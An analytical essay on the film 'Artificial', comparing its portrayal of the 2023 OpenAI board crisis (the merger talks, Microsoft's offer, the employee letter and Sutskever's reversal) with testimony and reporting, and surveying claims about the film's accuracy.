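The directors also considered letting a competitor run OpenAI. Sutskever testified that on the Saturday or Sunday a proposal arose for Anthropic to merge with OpenAI and take over its management. Toner told the other directors about it on a board call. A call with Anthropic's leaders, including Dario and Daniela Amodei, followed. Sutskever recalled that they were excited but raised practical obstacles, and that the discussions ended almost at once.

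He didn't know what the obstacles were. Marketing AI Institute suggests they involved each company's agreements with its investors. That is a reasonable guess, since Microsoft had backed OpenAI while Google and Amazon had backed Anthropic.

Sutskever was "very unhappy" about the idea of a merger. He said the other directors were "a lot more supportive", that none of them opposed it, and that Toner seemed keenest. After the transcript came out, Toner replied on X that this was false. She wrote that she had not made the call happen, and she disagreed that the other directors had supported a merger.

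Sutskever and Toner may not disagree about who started the merger talks. Marketing AI Institute writes that Sutskever identified Toner as the person who suggested the merger, but in the transcript he says he doesn't know whether she contacted Anthropic or Anthropic contacted her. The two do contradict each other about the board's attitude. Sutskever hated the proposal and could have mistaken willingness to listen for support. Toner has a reason to play down her interest, because her critics already accused her of favoring Anthropic. The talks themselves are documented. Toner doesn't deny that there was a call, and Reuters reported that Sutskever confirmed the talks again in front of the jury.

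Sutskever was dismayed by the proposed merger with Anthropic, which could have ended OpenAI as an independent company. He heard the plan a day or two after voting to remove Altman. His dismay matters more to the story of Altman's return than Anthropic's excitement, which Drew led with in *An OpenAI Founder Discusses Anthropic Merger Talks, Internal Beefs in Deposition*.

### Microsoft's offer

Late on Sunday night, Nadella posted that Altman and Brockman would join Microsoft, which made the staff's anger much more dangerous to the board. Hundreds of employees could now leave together for a company with enough computing power to continue their work. If they had quit separately, they would have scattered, and some would have changed their minds. Microsoft also had a license to OpenAI's technology, and Nadella told the journalist Kara Swisher that week that his company had all the rights it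 needed to carry on if OpenAI disappeared.

The employees wrote in their letter, quoted in SBS's *OpenAI is in crisis*, that Microsoft had assured them it had jobs for everyone. Microsoft's chief technology officer, Kevin Scott, then publicly promised to match their pay.

Microsoft probably didn't want OpenAI's staff to come. According to California Insider, Nadella testified that he made the offer to keep OpenAI from imploding and Microsoft from losing its investment. His behavior at the time supports this. The South China Morning Post reported in *Nearly all OpenAI staff threaten to go to Microsoft unless board quits* that Microsoft was already signaling on the Monday that it wouldn't oppose Altman's return to OpenAI. Hiring the whole staff would have been expensive and slow, and regulators would have looked at it closely.

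Microsoft's offer also gave the venture capitalists a reason to push harder for Altman's return to OpenAI. Fortune (2023) pointed out that firms such as Thrive Capital and Khosla Ventures might have funded a new company led by Altman, but they couldn't invest in a team inside Microsoft. If he stayed there, their stakes in OpenAI might become worthless.

### The employee letter

The letter began circulating in the early hours of Monday. According to Engadget, about 500 people had signed by the morning and more than 700 by the afternoon. Maginative later counted more than 737 signatures from a staff of 770, or about 96%. The Associated Press, in a story carried by The Philadelphia Inquirer (2023), said it could not confirm that every signature came from an employee, but nobody has seriously disputed the total.

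The employees told the directors that they had shown themselves "incapable of overseeing OpenAI", according to the text quoted by the Sun Journal. They complained that the directors had never given written evidence for their allegations. The employees wanted every director to resign, Altman and Brockman to return, and the board to appoint two new independent directors. They suggested people "such as Bret Taylor and Will Hurd", and Taylor did get a seat.

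The employees' threat to quit was less firm than many headlines suggested. According to *OpenAI Staff Threaten to Quit Unless Board Resigns*, the signatories warned that they "may" quit and follow Altman. Employees could sign without having decided to leave, and some hadn't. In December 2023, *Business Insider* reported that hardly anyone at OpenAI wanted to work for Microsoft, which employees saw as big and slow.

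Still, the directors couldn't safely assume the staff were bluffing. The Irish Times' *OpenAI board stands firm in face of staff revolt* (2023) described rivals "crawling all over" OpenAI's researchers on the Monday. Salesforce's chief executive, Marc Benioff, offered to match their salaries, and Mustafa Suleyman, then running the start-up Inflection, invited them to join him. Customers were asking two competitors, Anthropic and Cohere, about moving their business. The company might not have recovered even if only a quarter of the signatories had left.

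### Why they signed

OpenAI's employees had a lot of money at stake that week. Much of their pay was a form of equity, and because OpenAI was private, they could sell it only when the company arranged for an investor to buy it. In November 2023 the company was preparing such a sale, with Thrive Capital as the lead buyer. Bloomberg had reported in October that the sale would value OpenAI at about $86 billion, roughly three times its valuation earlier that year. Long-serving employees could each make millions of dollars.

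The sale depended on OpenAI holding together, because no investor would pay that price for a company whose founders had left and whose researchers were about to follow. Employees who wanted the money therefore had good reason to want Altman back, whatever they thought of him. *The New York Times* reported in February 2024 that the sale had gone through at a valuation of at least $80 billion.

The cult around Altman that Adams saw in the film had some basis in fact. Over the weekend, dozens of employees replied to Altman's posts on X with hearts, and on the Monday research scientist Noam Brown wrote that "this is not a civil war". But the letter is poor evidence of devotion, because people with no special feeling for Altman had at least two reasons besides money to sign it.

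One reason employees supported Altman's return was fear that OpenAI would collapse. Most of the staff didn't know Shear, and the board had not told them why it had fired Altman. An employee who had never met Altman could reasonably conclude that bringing him back was the quickest way to save the project and everyone's jobs.

The other was pressure from colleagues. *Business Insider* reported that a group of longtime employees, the ones with the most influence and equity, had drafted the letter and called others late on Sunday night to urge them to sign. Some staff said they had felt pushed. One employee disagreed, arguing that peer pressure couldn't have got half the company to sign between two and three in the morning. But the speed could equally be evidence of peer pressure. Once 500 people had signed, anyone who hadn't risked standing out, and would have to face the same colleagues and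 very possibly the same chief executive a week later. In her 2024 podcast interview, Toner said that employees had seen Altman retaliate against critics and were afraid to oppose him. She added that they believed the only choices were his immediate return or the destruction of the company.

Fortune's reporter had also heard that one of the venture capital firms helped draft the petition. If so, the revolt was less spontaneous than it looked, though that wouldn't mean the people who signed the petition were insincere.

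Fear that OpenAI would collapse was probably the main reason employees signed the letter. It applied to nearly everyone, including recent hires with little equity and executives who distrusted Altman. The share sale meant that long-serving employees had much more money to lose. Pressure from colleagues most likely explains the last couple of hundred signatures, since 96% of a 770-person company almost never agree on anything. Loyalty is the hardest motive to measure, because loyal and frightened employees acted the same way that week.

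### Sutskever changes sides

On Sunday night, Sutskever was still telling staff that Altman wasn't coming back. By Monday morning he had said publicly that he regretted taking part in Altman's removal, and had signed the letter calling on the board, including him, to resign. "I never intended to harm OpenAI," he wrote on X, promising to do everything he could "to reunite the company".

*The Wall Street Journal* reported that Sutskever changed his mind after intense talks with employees and a conversation at OpenAI's office with Brockman's wife, Anna, who cried and pleaded with him to reconsider. Sutskever had officiated at the Brockmans' wedding. The account comes from unnamed people, so outsiders cannot tell how much the conversation moved him. Brockman testified that he and Sutskever had been "joined at the hip", so Anna's distress plausibly made the damage feel personal in a way that a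 petition could not.

His regret in 2023 over what the vote had done to OpenAI was real. Two and a half years later, he testified about the company under oath. "I felt like I put my life into it," he told the jury, according to WIRED, "and I didn't want it to be destroyed." He did not withdraw his criticism of Altman. He said he had supported the firing because no company could reach a grand goal if its executives lacked correct information.

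The obvious alternative explanation is that Sutskever signed to protect his equity. He disclosed at the trial that his stake was worth about $7 billion, with the business valued at $850 billion. At a valuation of $86 billion, the same percentage would have been worth roughly $700 million, though share sales and new investors may have changed his percentage. When Musk's lawyer asked in the deposition whether he had been worried about losing his equity, he answered, "I was not concerned," but the question was about the Saturday, two days before he signed. If he had cared mainly about his equity, he also probably wouldn't have started a risky boardroom revolt a few weeks before a share sale.

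Accounts of Altman's return usually give the merger proposal too little attention. The proposal alarmed Sutskever before he publicly changed sides, and he saw from it that his fellow directors might accept an outcome he couldn't stand. After hearing both the proposal and Toner's remark about the company's destruction, he would have realized that he and the other directors no longer wanted the same thing.

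After Sutskever signed the employee letter on Monday, Toner, McCauley and D'Angelo could still outvote him, because only four directors remained with Altman and Brockman gone. But the three had lost their only colleague inside the company, who had supplied the memos and could have defended the decision to OpenAI's researchers. Critics of the firing could now point out that its leading advocate had doubts too.

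### The settlement

Toner, McCauley and D'Angelo held out for another day and a half and won concessions. The employees had demanded that all the directors resign, but D'Angelo stayed. Toner, McCauley and Sutskever left the board, Taylor became chair, and Summers took the third seat. Altman got his job back and Brockman returned to the company, but neither regained his board seat. Altman also agreed to an inquiry into the events, which became the WilmerHale review.

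Altman returned to a company whose new board was supposed to investigate him and still included one of the directors who had fired him. His victory was therefore incomplete, which is hard to reconcile with Cheshire's word "overthrow".

Microsoft had no seat or vote on OpenAI's board, but it had a say in who those directors were. Nadella acknowledged at the trial that he and his colleagues had discussed 14 possible board members. WIRED reported that they vetoed at least two and that one of the 14 later joined. Nadella described this as offering suggestions. At the end of November, OpenAI also gave Microsoft a nonvoting observer seat on the board.

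The limits on Altman lasted less than four months. On 8 March 2024, when OpenAI published its summary of the WilmerHale findings, he rejoined the board along with three new directors.

Sutskever left OpenAI in May 2024. He founded Safe Superintelligence because, he testified, he had "a big new vision" that suited a new company better. Shortly after he left, OpenAI disbanded the team he had helped lead, which worked on the safety of future models. An OpenAI lawyer said at the trial that he had been estranged from Altman and Brockman since the firing, despite attempts to repair the relationship. Murati announced her departure in September 2024 and now runs her own start-up, Thinking Machines Lab.

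### The campaign in the film

Early accounts suggest the film presents Altman's return as something he does to other people. Bautista says the film continues through the reinstatement and calls the "ouster weekend" its climax. In Bautista's account, Altman "regains control of the company" and drops his facade once he has leverage. World of Reel, relaying early reactions, says the first half focuses on Sutskever and the attention gradually shifts to Altman.

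Microsoft appears in the film through a dinner at which Altman courts Nadella. It is unclear whether the film also shows Nadella's job offer to Altman. The same is true of the employee letter, the share sale, the Anthropic call, Sutskever's reversal and the final scene. The draft script described in The A.V. Club's *Screenplay for Luca Guadagnino's OpenAI movie reportedly features Elon Musk* (2025) can't settle these points because of the later reshoots.

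If the film ends on the Tuesday night, Altman has won and Sutskever has lost his board seat. If it continues to the spring of 2024, viewers will also see Altman regain his own seat and Sutskever leave OpenAI. Neither ending would be false, but the later one would make the settlement look like a pause in Altman's rise, which is closer to what happened.

The share sale would be the most serious omission because, without it, employees demanding their leader's return look like the cult that Adams describes. Including it would show that they had mortgages and stock to think about, and the audience would have to wonder how many of them would have signed for any chief executive whose departure threatened the deal.

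Altman's own skill did matter. He had spent years winning the trust of Nadella and of investors, so in the crisis they wanted him rather than a capable replacement. He kept the Microsoft job open while he negotiated, which strengthened his position because he could walk away, and he sensibly gave up his board seat to return. California Insider quotes him telling the jury that he would have had a "much easier life" at Microsoft, which is probably true.

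But the pressures on everyone else explain more of Altman's return than his charm does. The board had offered no reasons for firing him. Investors stood to lose billions, a share sale was weeks away, and Microsoft could take in the entire staff. A much less charming chief executive would have had a good chance of returning under those conditions. Even at his most persuasive, Altman might have failed if the directors had published two or three solid examples of his misleading people on the Friday they fired him. The best evidence is that Murati and Sutskever signed the employee letter calling for his return. They had supplied the case against him and believed that he misled people, so his charm was not what persuaded them.

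## What Altman, the filmmakers and critics say about accuracy

In a *Vanity Fair* interview published in early October 2026, Altman, who had seen the trailer for *Artificial* but not the film, said, "I don't think they're going for accuracy" (quoted in Stern, 2026, *Sam Altman Reacts to Andrew Garfield's 'Artificial' Imitation*). He thought the filmmakers were trying to make a good movie and might succeed. Sottile (2026), however, writes in *Hollywood turns on big tech* that Altman thinks the film looks terrible.

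Altman said that Garfield had got his walk right. Mark Zuckerberg gave similarly faint praise to *The Social Network*, the 2010 film about Facebook in which Garfield also starred. He told a Stanford audience that the filmmakers had matched his shirts and fleeces, but he also complained that they had got his motives wrong. Altman's only specific complaint in the remarks that Stern quotes is about a bunker.

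Altman was present for many of the events in the film, so he is well placed to correct individual details. His view of the film as a whole was only a prediction, and he stood to benefit if audiences doubted the film.

It is unclear what Sutskever, Murati, Toner, Brockman and Musk think of the film. Sutskever's opinion would be especially useful, since only he and Altman could confirm or deny their private conversations.

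### The bunker

In the trailer, Garfield's Altman enters a bunker with firearms on the walls. The Tech Times UK headline *Sam Altman's AI Doomsday Fears Come to Life in 'Artificial'* (2026) presents the scene as depicting his real fears. Altman told *Vanity Fair*, "There's no bunker with firearms on the wall." He admitted to a "survivalist mindset" and said his ranch could run off-grid.

He had been more forthcoming in a 2016 *New Yorker* profile by Tad Friend, in which he said he had guns, gold, antibiotics, batteries, water, gas masks, and potassium iodide, which protects the thyroid from some radiation. He also had land in Big Sur, on the California coast, that he could fly to. He had in mind disasters such as an engineered virus and an attack by AI.

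The profile is good evidence that Altman owned guns in 2016 and had prepared for a catastrophe. It doesn't show that he had an underground shelter or displayed his guns. In July 2025 he told the podcaster Theo Von that he had reinforced concrete basements but nothing he would call a bunker, so part of the dispute is about what counts as a bunker. His October denial was also narrow, and would be true even if he had a fortified basement and kept guns out of sight.

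Altman's survivalism is documented, but there is no support for the armed bunker. His own preparations also make it less likely that the film borrowed the bunker from Sutskever, who had told his team they would build one. The scene's irony, that a man who promises great benefits from AI has prepared for it to go wrong, is fair, since Altman was already running OpenAI with Musk when he listed his supplies for Friend.

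### The wave outside Altman's house

The A.V. Club's *Andrew Garfield and Sam Altman can't agree on whether they've met* describes their disagreement. Altman told *Vanity Fair* that he was walking to get coffee one morning when he came across cameras and a man dressed like him, with the same backpack and walk. He said they waved and went on.

At the question-and-answer session after the New York premiere, Garfield first denied having met Altman during filming. *Andrew Garfield Disputes Sam Altman's Claim That They Met While Filming 'Artificial'* (Stern, 2026) reports that he confirmed the crew had filmed outside Altman's home but said, "We didn't see him at all that day we were shooting." In November, Garfield told *GQ* that he had heard Altman was out and that he had seen only a security guard. *Andrew Garfield Disputes Sam Altman's Story About Meeting on 'Artificial' Set* (Welch, 2026)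 quotes his guess that Altman "maybe mistook someone else for me". An OpenAI representative told *GQ* that Altman had been at home and had waved. Later that month, Garfield told *Vanity Fair* that he had looked out for Altman all day and had checked the windows of passing cars.

Altman and Garfield may both be sincere. Film crews often dress a stand-in or a double in the star's costume, and Altman could have waved at one. Garfield can't know whom Altman saw. OpenAI's statement adds little, because the company presumably got its information from Altman.

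Monica Barbaro, who plays Murati, also doubted Altman's story and said it "feels textbook to me". The A.V. Club took this as a reference to his reputation for deception. A reputation is weak evidence about what happened on one morning, and viewers could easily make the same mistake after watching Garfield's Altman lie on screen. Two people with little to lose disagree about something as trivial as the wave, and much of what is known about the five days depends on the memories of people who had far more at stake.

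### Amazon's withdrawal and Neon's purchase

Amazon MGM Studios developed the $40 million film and planned to release it in early 2027. On 19 June 2026, the studio announced that it would not release it, according to TheWrap's *Luca Guadagnino Speaks Out on ‘Artificial’ Fallout*. Amazon had invested $50 billion in OpenAI a few months earlier. The studio denied that the film's subject or tone had influenced the decision. Netflix and Focus Features also dropped out as possible buyers before Neon bought the film in late June.

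Altman told *Vanity Fair* that he had not spoken to Amazon about the film, did not know of anyone who had, and had never discussed it with Amazon's founder, Jeff Bezos.

The timing makes it reasonable to suspect that Amazon wanted to avoid offending a business partner, but a studio might also drop a film because its lawyers were worried about particular scenes or because it didn't expect the film to make money. Even if Amazon did want to avoid giving offense, that wouldn't show whether the film is accurate, because OpenAI could be embarrassed by either an accurate film or an unfair one.

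In an interview on Italian television in June, Guadagnino compared *Artificial* to *The Reagans*, a 2003 drama about Ronald and Nancy Reagan that CBS cancelled under pressure from Republicans and a smaller channel later showed. The pressure was political, but the critics also had a valid complaint about accuracy. The script had Reagan make a cruel remark about people with AIDS, and its writer admitted having no evidence that he had said it.

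### What the filmmakers say about their methods

Garfield has described his sources in the most detail. He said he worked from "the script and court transcripts and interviews and research" and added, "we were telling a story", as quoted in The Playlist's *Andrew Garfield, Who Plays Sam Altman In ‘Artificial,’ Says OpenAI/Tech Is Doing* (2026). He didn't contact Altman beforehand but would be happy to meet him, according to *Andrew Garfield didn't contact Sam Altman ahead of portrayal in Artificial*.

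Garfield also had a strong opinion of Altman, whom he plays. He thinks AI will do great damage to "the soul of humanity" and that anyone who takes responsibility for it must be able to dissociate. He prepared by looking for the power-hungry opportunist in himself. Actors often work this way, but it means he began with a moral judgment and used the research to express it through voice and movement.

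Barbaro called the actors' task "heavily research-based" in The Playlist's *Monica Barbaro Says Luca Guadagnino’s ‘Artificial’ Is Both A “Madcap Comedy” & “A Horror Story”*. She said the material was challenging because of how the film portrays living people. She also recalled that Guadagnino called it a madcap comedy one day and a horror story the next. When the project was announced, TheWrap's *Luca Guadagnino Logs Onto AI Comedy ‘Artificial’ at Amazon MGM* called Rich's script a "comedic drama". Exaggeration is useful in both comedy and horror, so even a well-researched film of this kind will probably make people seem sillier or more sinister than they were.

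The research also had to stop before much of the best evidence existed. Journalists were already describing Rich's script in the summer of 2025. Sutskever's deposition came that October, and the trial ended a month before Amazon dropped the nearly finished film. The A.V. Club reports that the production cast the film quickly and shot it in about two months to keep up with events at OpenAI. Rich may have added some of the testimony in reshoots, but he can't have built the story around it.

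That partly excuses some of the film's departures from the record. For example, by the time the jury heard Murati's own account of her motives, it was probably too late to change her character's.

Rich's interest in AI predates the film. Cheshire reports that at the New York question-and-answer session, Rich said he had been worried about AI since a childhood friend warned him of the dangers. He may have meant the friend at OpenAI who showed him and two others an early language model, which they used to produce *I Am Code*, a 2023 book of AI-written poems. If so, Rich had a personal link to the company, but that wouldn't show which scenes are based on information from inside it.

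Guadagnino talks about the film's theme more than its facts. In an Italian interview that TheWrap translated with Google Translate, he said the film was about a small oligarchy with "truly radical control" over the United States and the world. He said the "perfect image" of this was driverless cars passing homeless people in San Francisco. The record partly supports that theme, since a handful of investors and executives greatly influenced who would run OpenAI. But a director who wants to portray an oligarchy has a reason to make its members look more powerful and less confused than they were during the weekend of the crisis.

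None of these remarks identifies which dialogue Rich invented. Studios usually have lawyers review scripts about living people and ask the writer to source each damaging claim. No public account of such a review for *Artificial* has turned up, and it is unclear whether the film carries an on-screen disclaimer.

### What critics mean by accuracy

Critics who discuss accuracy are often judging different things. Cheshire credits Rich with studying AI in depth and finds "a sense of authenticity" in the script, even though it condenses the story. He is praising how convincing the film's AI world feels, including its flurries of jargon, rather than checking facts.

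*The Hollywood Reporter* came closer to judging the film's accuracy, calling it "notably faithful" and at times "dutifully chronological", as quoted in mxdwn Movies' *Luca Guadagnino's 'Artificial' Praised For Its Nuanced, Unflattering Portrayal Of Sam Altman* (2026). But the review also found Garfield's Altman cartoonish at times and thought he was after "a different kind of spiritual truth".

Olga Artemyeva, who reviewed the film for ScreenAnarchy, is the harshest critic of its accuracy. She writes that it takes place in its own simplified version of reality, where supposedly smart people are "purposefully dumbed down" to make the message clear. Her view is compatible with *The Hollywood Reporter*'s, because a film can put events in the right order and still get the people wrong. But she disagrees with Cheshire, who thinks Borisov's Sutskever is the film's most realistic performance. She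 finds Sutskever an abstraction and credits Garfield with making Altman a convincing human being.

Her complaint is easier to check against the record than Cheshire's praise, and Sutskever's 2017 email and his secrecy in 2023 support it.

*The Reviews Are In* (Dellinger, 2026) collects other opinions from the morning after the premiere, when the film had a 92% score on Rotten Tomatoes from 12 reviews. That score shows how many critics liked the film and doesn't measure its accuracy. Several of the quoted reviews describe Altman as a character type. *IndieWire* compared him to a cross between Regina George, the school bully in *Mean Girls*, and Agent Smith, the villain of *The Matrix*, while *TheWrap* called him a "master of seduction". The *Financial Times* questioned Garfield's likeness to Altman, saying he lacked "a certain spooky visionary vibe". This could be a real gap, because Altman's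 talk of the future was a large part of how he won over investors and staff.

Reed Albergotti, Semafor's technology editor, objected before any critic had reviewed the film. Albergotti (2026), in *Trailer for Altman biopic misses the real drama*, argues that a Bond film without James Bond is less interesting than what happened. He was judging a teaser of little more than a minute, which may have left out the film's quieter scenes. But The A.V. Club also called Garfield's Altman a Bond villain after seeing the whole film. Albergotti's point is about drama as much as accuracy, and the record supports him. Altman's own accusers signed a letter to bring him back, which is more interesting than a villain who plans everything.

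### Dramatic licence and living people

One argument for letting the film invent things is that nobody recorded most of the private conversations between Altman and Sutskever, so a writer who refused to invent dialogue couldn't show their friendship. Another is that audiences know they are watching actors. Aaron Sorkin defended invention bluntly while promoting *The Social Network*, saying he wanted to be faithful to storytelling rather than to the truth.

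People are already treating *Artificial* as an explanation of what happened. According to mxdwn Movies, Dennis Lim, who runs the New York Film Festival, introduced the premiere by saying that the film shows how we got here. *In 'Artificial,' Luca Guadagnino Thinks We Are All Pretty Much Screwed* (Ryan, 2026) says the film does a great job of explaining "who these people are" and what motivates them. The A.V. Club writes that it "seeks to correct the record". If professional critics watch it this way, most other viewers probably will too, and few of them will have read Sutskever's deposition.

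In a 2009 experiment, psychologist Andrew Butler and colleagues had students read accurate texts about historical events and watch clips from feature films, some of which contained errors. When asked a week later what the text had said, the students often gave the film's error. Warning them beforehand about the specific error helped a great deal, but a general warning that films can be inaccurate helped much less. A standard disclaimer that some events and dialogue are fictional is a general warning, so it probably wouldn't stop viewers from believing in the bunker.

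American law gives filmmakers a lot of freedom in portraying public figures, who have to show in a defamation suit that the filmmakers knew a damaging claim was false or recklessly ignored the possibility. But in 2023 a federal judge let former New York prosecutor Linda Fairstein proceed with part of her suit against Netflix over *When They See Us*, a 2019 drama about five teenagers wrongly convicted of rape. The judge cited evidence that the filmmakers had attributed actions and views to Fairstein that their own research didn't support. The parties settled in 2024, and Netflix moved its disclaimer to the start of each episode.

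The judge's distinction is also useful outside court. Invented dialogue is easy to defend when it expresses something a person is known to have thought or done. Altman's speech about the Golden Gate Bridge does little harm, because he did recruit for OpenAI by talking about a grand future. Giving him Sutskever's "Feel the AGI" chant is much harder to defend, because *The Atlantic* had already reported that Sutskever led it, so the film had no gap to fill.
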